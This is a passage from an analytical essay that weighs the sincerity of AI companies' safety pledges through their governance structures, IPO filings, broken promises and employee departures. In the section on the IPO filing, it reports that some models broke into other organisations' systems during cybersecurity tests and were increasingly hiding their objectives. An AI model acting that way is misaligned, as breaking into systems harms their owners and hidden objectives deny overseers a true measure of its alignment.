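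Anthropic lost some months of general sales of its best model. In return, it got enormous publicity, close work with some of the world's richest companies, and a lower risk that a customer would use Claude in a disastrous attack. Competitors also had less chance to study the model. Anthropic may not have had enough computers to serve everyone anyway. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company admitted in its filing to go public that it had underestimated how much computing power it needed.

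A commercially motivated company could easily have made the same choice, and OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model of its own about a week later. The release is therefore weak evidence about motives. But because restrictions like these can also serve commercial interests, outsiders can expect them to last, at least until a competitor sells an equally capable model to everyone.

### Companies that dropped their limits

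In 2018, after thousands of employees protested a Pentagon project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the promise in February 2025. Two Google executives explained that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Five months later, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

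Other AI companies had eased their limits on military use earlier. OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to the US military that November. In February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing, xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms for using its Grok models on classified systems.

The companies could profit from these changes, since governments are rich customers. But the changes are poor evidence that the companies' fears about AI are fake, because someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and also that the American military needs it more than the Chinese military does. The changes are better evidence of how reliable the companies' pledges are. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years, and the company ended it by editing a web page. The staff who had won the pledge could not save it, partly because by 2025 Google's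 competitors were all willing to do military work.

### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

Both OpenAI and Anthropic tried to make their promises harder to abandon by limiting what investors can decide.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that the nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' profits. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it could not run OpenAI without staff or funding, so he returned.

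In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It backed down in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Under an October 2025 settlement, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company and can appoint and dismiss the company's directors. One of the foundation's committees can stop a release on safety grounds. But the cap on profits is gone, and nearly the same people sat on both organizations' boards when the deal took effect, so the foundation was mostly supervising itself. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if this structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

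Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of its board through a special class of stock (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

The trust had less control in practice. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the board had seven seats in October 2026, four of which belonged to the trust. One of those four was vacant. If the trust's three directors disagreed with the other three, Amodei would win, because he was one of the other three and, as chief executive, could break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public.

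When Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, it added a single share for its seven founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the warning to ordinary shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

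| Structure | What it controls | Who can change or end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | All of OpenAI's directors | OpenAI, if the two attorneys general agree |
| Anthropic's trust | Most of Anthropic's directors | The founders and employees together can overrule it, according to Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic founders' share | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters | It lapses once fewer than three founders have belonged to the group for 90 days |

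The trust therefore protects Anthropic's mission from investors better than from the company's founders. It can't set strategy or approve individual releases, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out, so its main power is choosing directors. Mowshowitz calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its four trustees include former US central bank chair Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, but nobody whose main work is AI safety.

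Public benefit status is also a loose constraint. Experts in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said in the same story that the status does let directors turn down an offer like Elon Musk's for Twitter, which was so high that an ordinary board had to accept it. But a company can give the status up. xAI had done so by May 2024 without announcing it, in the same months that Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

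None of this seems to have cost Anthropic much. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public purpose. But Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and on 19 November its shares opened 34% above their initial price (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Founders who keep control of a company worth more than a trillion dollars have not made a sacrifice, so the structure is weak evidence of their sincerity. It does mean that if Anthropic weakens another safety promise, its leaders can't say that shareholders outvoted them.

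The founders still have a financial reason to avoid a long pause. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the initial price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the personal motive, but founders may want a high share price just as much when the money will go to good causes.

### What Anthropic told investors

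Anthropic's list of risks takes up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. It includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that an AI catastrophe could cause more damage than any insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, could cover. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It said that its models were getting better at hiding their objectives, which might make it harder to measure how well they are aligned.

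Shareholders can sue a company that hides a known danger, so these warnings are more than empty talk. But the same law encourages a company to list every danger its lawyers can think of, whether or not its executives worry about them. Anthropic's description of its own business is more informative, because in it the company tells investors that competition could override safety. It says its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

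Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic plans to use its AI to build better AI, expects to lose to its rivals if it fails, and would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model on its own. Either the filing understated what the company was willing to do, or the six-week delay was too short to count as slowing down.

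Anthropic may face more pressure from its contracts than from its shareholders. By Mowshowitz's count, it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion on hand. Mills reports that some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain payments could trigger defaults on others. Anthropic could afford a six-week pause on those terms, but during a two-year pause it would still owe payments while competitors took its customers. Amodei has said "we would stop" if safe AI proved impossible, but whether Anthropic did so would depend on its creditors as well as on his beliefs.

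### OpenAI's missing computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded because it didn't cover computing power OpenAI secured later. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of what it had in 2023 is less than 1% of what it has in 2026.

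People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024 said that the team never got near 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. That month both of its leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

This is unusually good evidence about a promise, because the promise specified how much computing power would be provided, and the person who was supposed to receive it said he didn't get enough. It is less clear whether OpenAI was insincere in 2023. ChatGPT's growth left the company short of chips for paying customers, and managers who meant the promise may have delayed keeping it month after month.

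Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks and leads safety research there. OpenAI set up another team, for "mission alignment", in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. OpenAI added monitoring when it paused part of Astra's development in August 2026. This suggests a more serious effort than in 2024, though outsiders can't easily check how much computing power the monitoring uses.

### Why former employees kept quiet

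Leike's criticism stood out partly because OpenAI had been discouraging such criticism. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to their shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. OpenAI dropped the requirement and released most former employees from their promises. Two months later Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism, and said it would not enforce those clauses.

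Until then, outsiders could learn almost nothing from the silence of people who had left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign, and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He couldn't have known that the company would back down and let him keep them, so his refusal is a much costlier signal than most of what AI companies have done.

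In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public about AI's dangers. California's SB 53 has since granted part of this right by protecting reports to the authorities, but it doesn't protect employees who only criticize their employer in a public post.

### Departures in 2025 and 2026

Later departures have been harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026, two weeks before the company withdrew its pause commitment. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no example. He also said he might study poetry. His letter fits the view that competition weakens good intentions, but that sentence is general enough that many people could write it about a hospital or a charity.

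Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week because it had begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over the Pentagon agreement, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. Neither was mainly complaining about catastrophic risk, but Kalinowski's resignation shows that disagreement over military use continued inside OpenAI after its leaders had made the agreement.

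A count of departures means very little on its own, since AI researchers often change jobs, many of them for much higher pay. People who leave angry may exaggerate, and those who join a competitor or start a campaign gain from criticising their old employer. Former employees may also know only about their own team. Their claims deserve more weight when they include details the company could refute if they were false, as Leike's did, or when speaking out was expensive for them, as it was for Kokotajlo.

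Current employees have stronger reasons than former ones to speak well of their company. At Anthropic and OpenAI, they often own shares worth millions. People who concluded that the company was reckless are also more likely to have left, so the remaining staff are probably more optimistic than current and former insiders as a whole. Criticism from a current employee, such as Joshua Achiam's public comment on OpenAI's subpoenas, is therefore stronger evidence than praise.

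### Musk v. OpenAI

The most revealing private records came from a lawsuit by Musk, who had an obvious interest in the result. He helped found OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars, left its board in 2018, and started xAI in 2023. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit mission he had funded.

Some of the messages support the founders' sincerity. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman was worried about AI long before he had anything to sell, and he was already reasoning the way companies in a race do. However, he wanted help from Musk, who was famous for fearing AI, so he had a reason to sound worried.

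In 2017, while the founders were arguing with Musk about control, Brockman asked himself in his private diary what would bring him $1 billion. He also wrote that telling Musk they were committed to the nonprofit would have been a lie if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI said that Musk's lawyers had taken the entries out of context, and that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his control. At the trial, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion.

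The case also revealed the thinking behind Altman's removal in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of it with the other people involved. This makes the board's decision somewhat weaker evidence for outsiders who had taken it as independent confirmation of the complaints about Altman.

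Each side chose the documents that helped it, but could also publish what the other had left out, so the record is more balanced than the Uber Files. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken a promise to him. Musk said he would appeal.

Brockman's diary makes it hard to sort AI executives into the sincere and the cynical. He was thinking about getting rich and worrying about being dishonest in the same few months. One person can have divided motives, just as a company can when its researchers and investors want different things.
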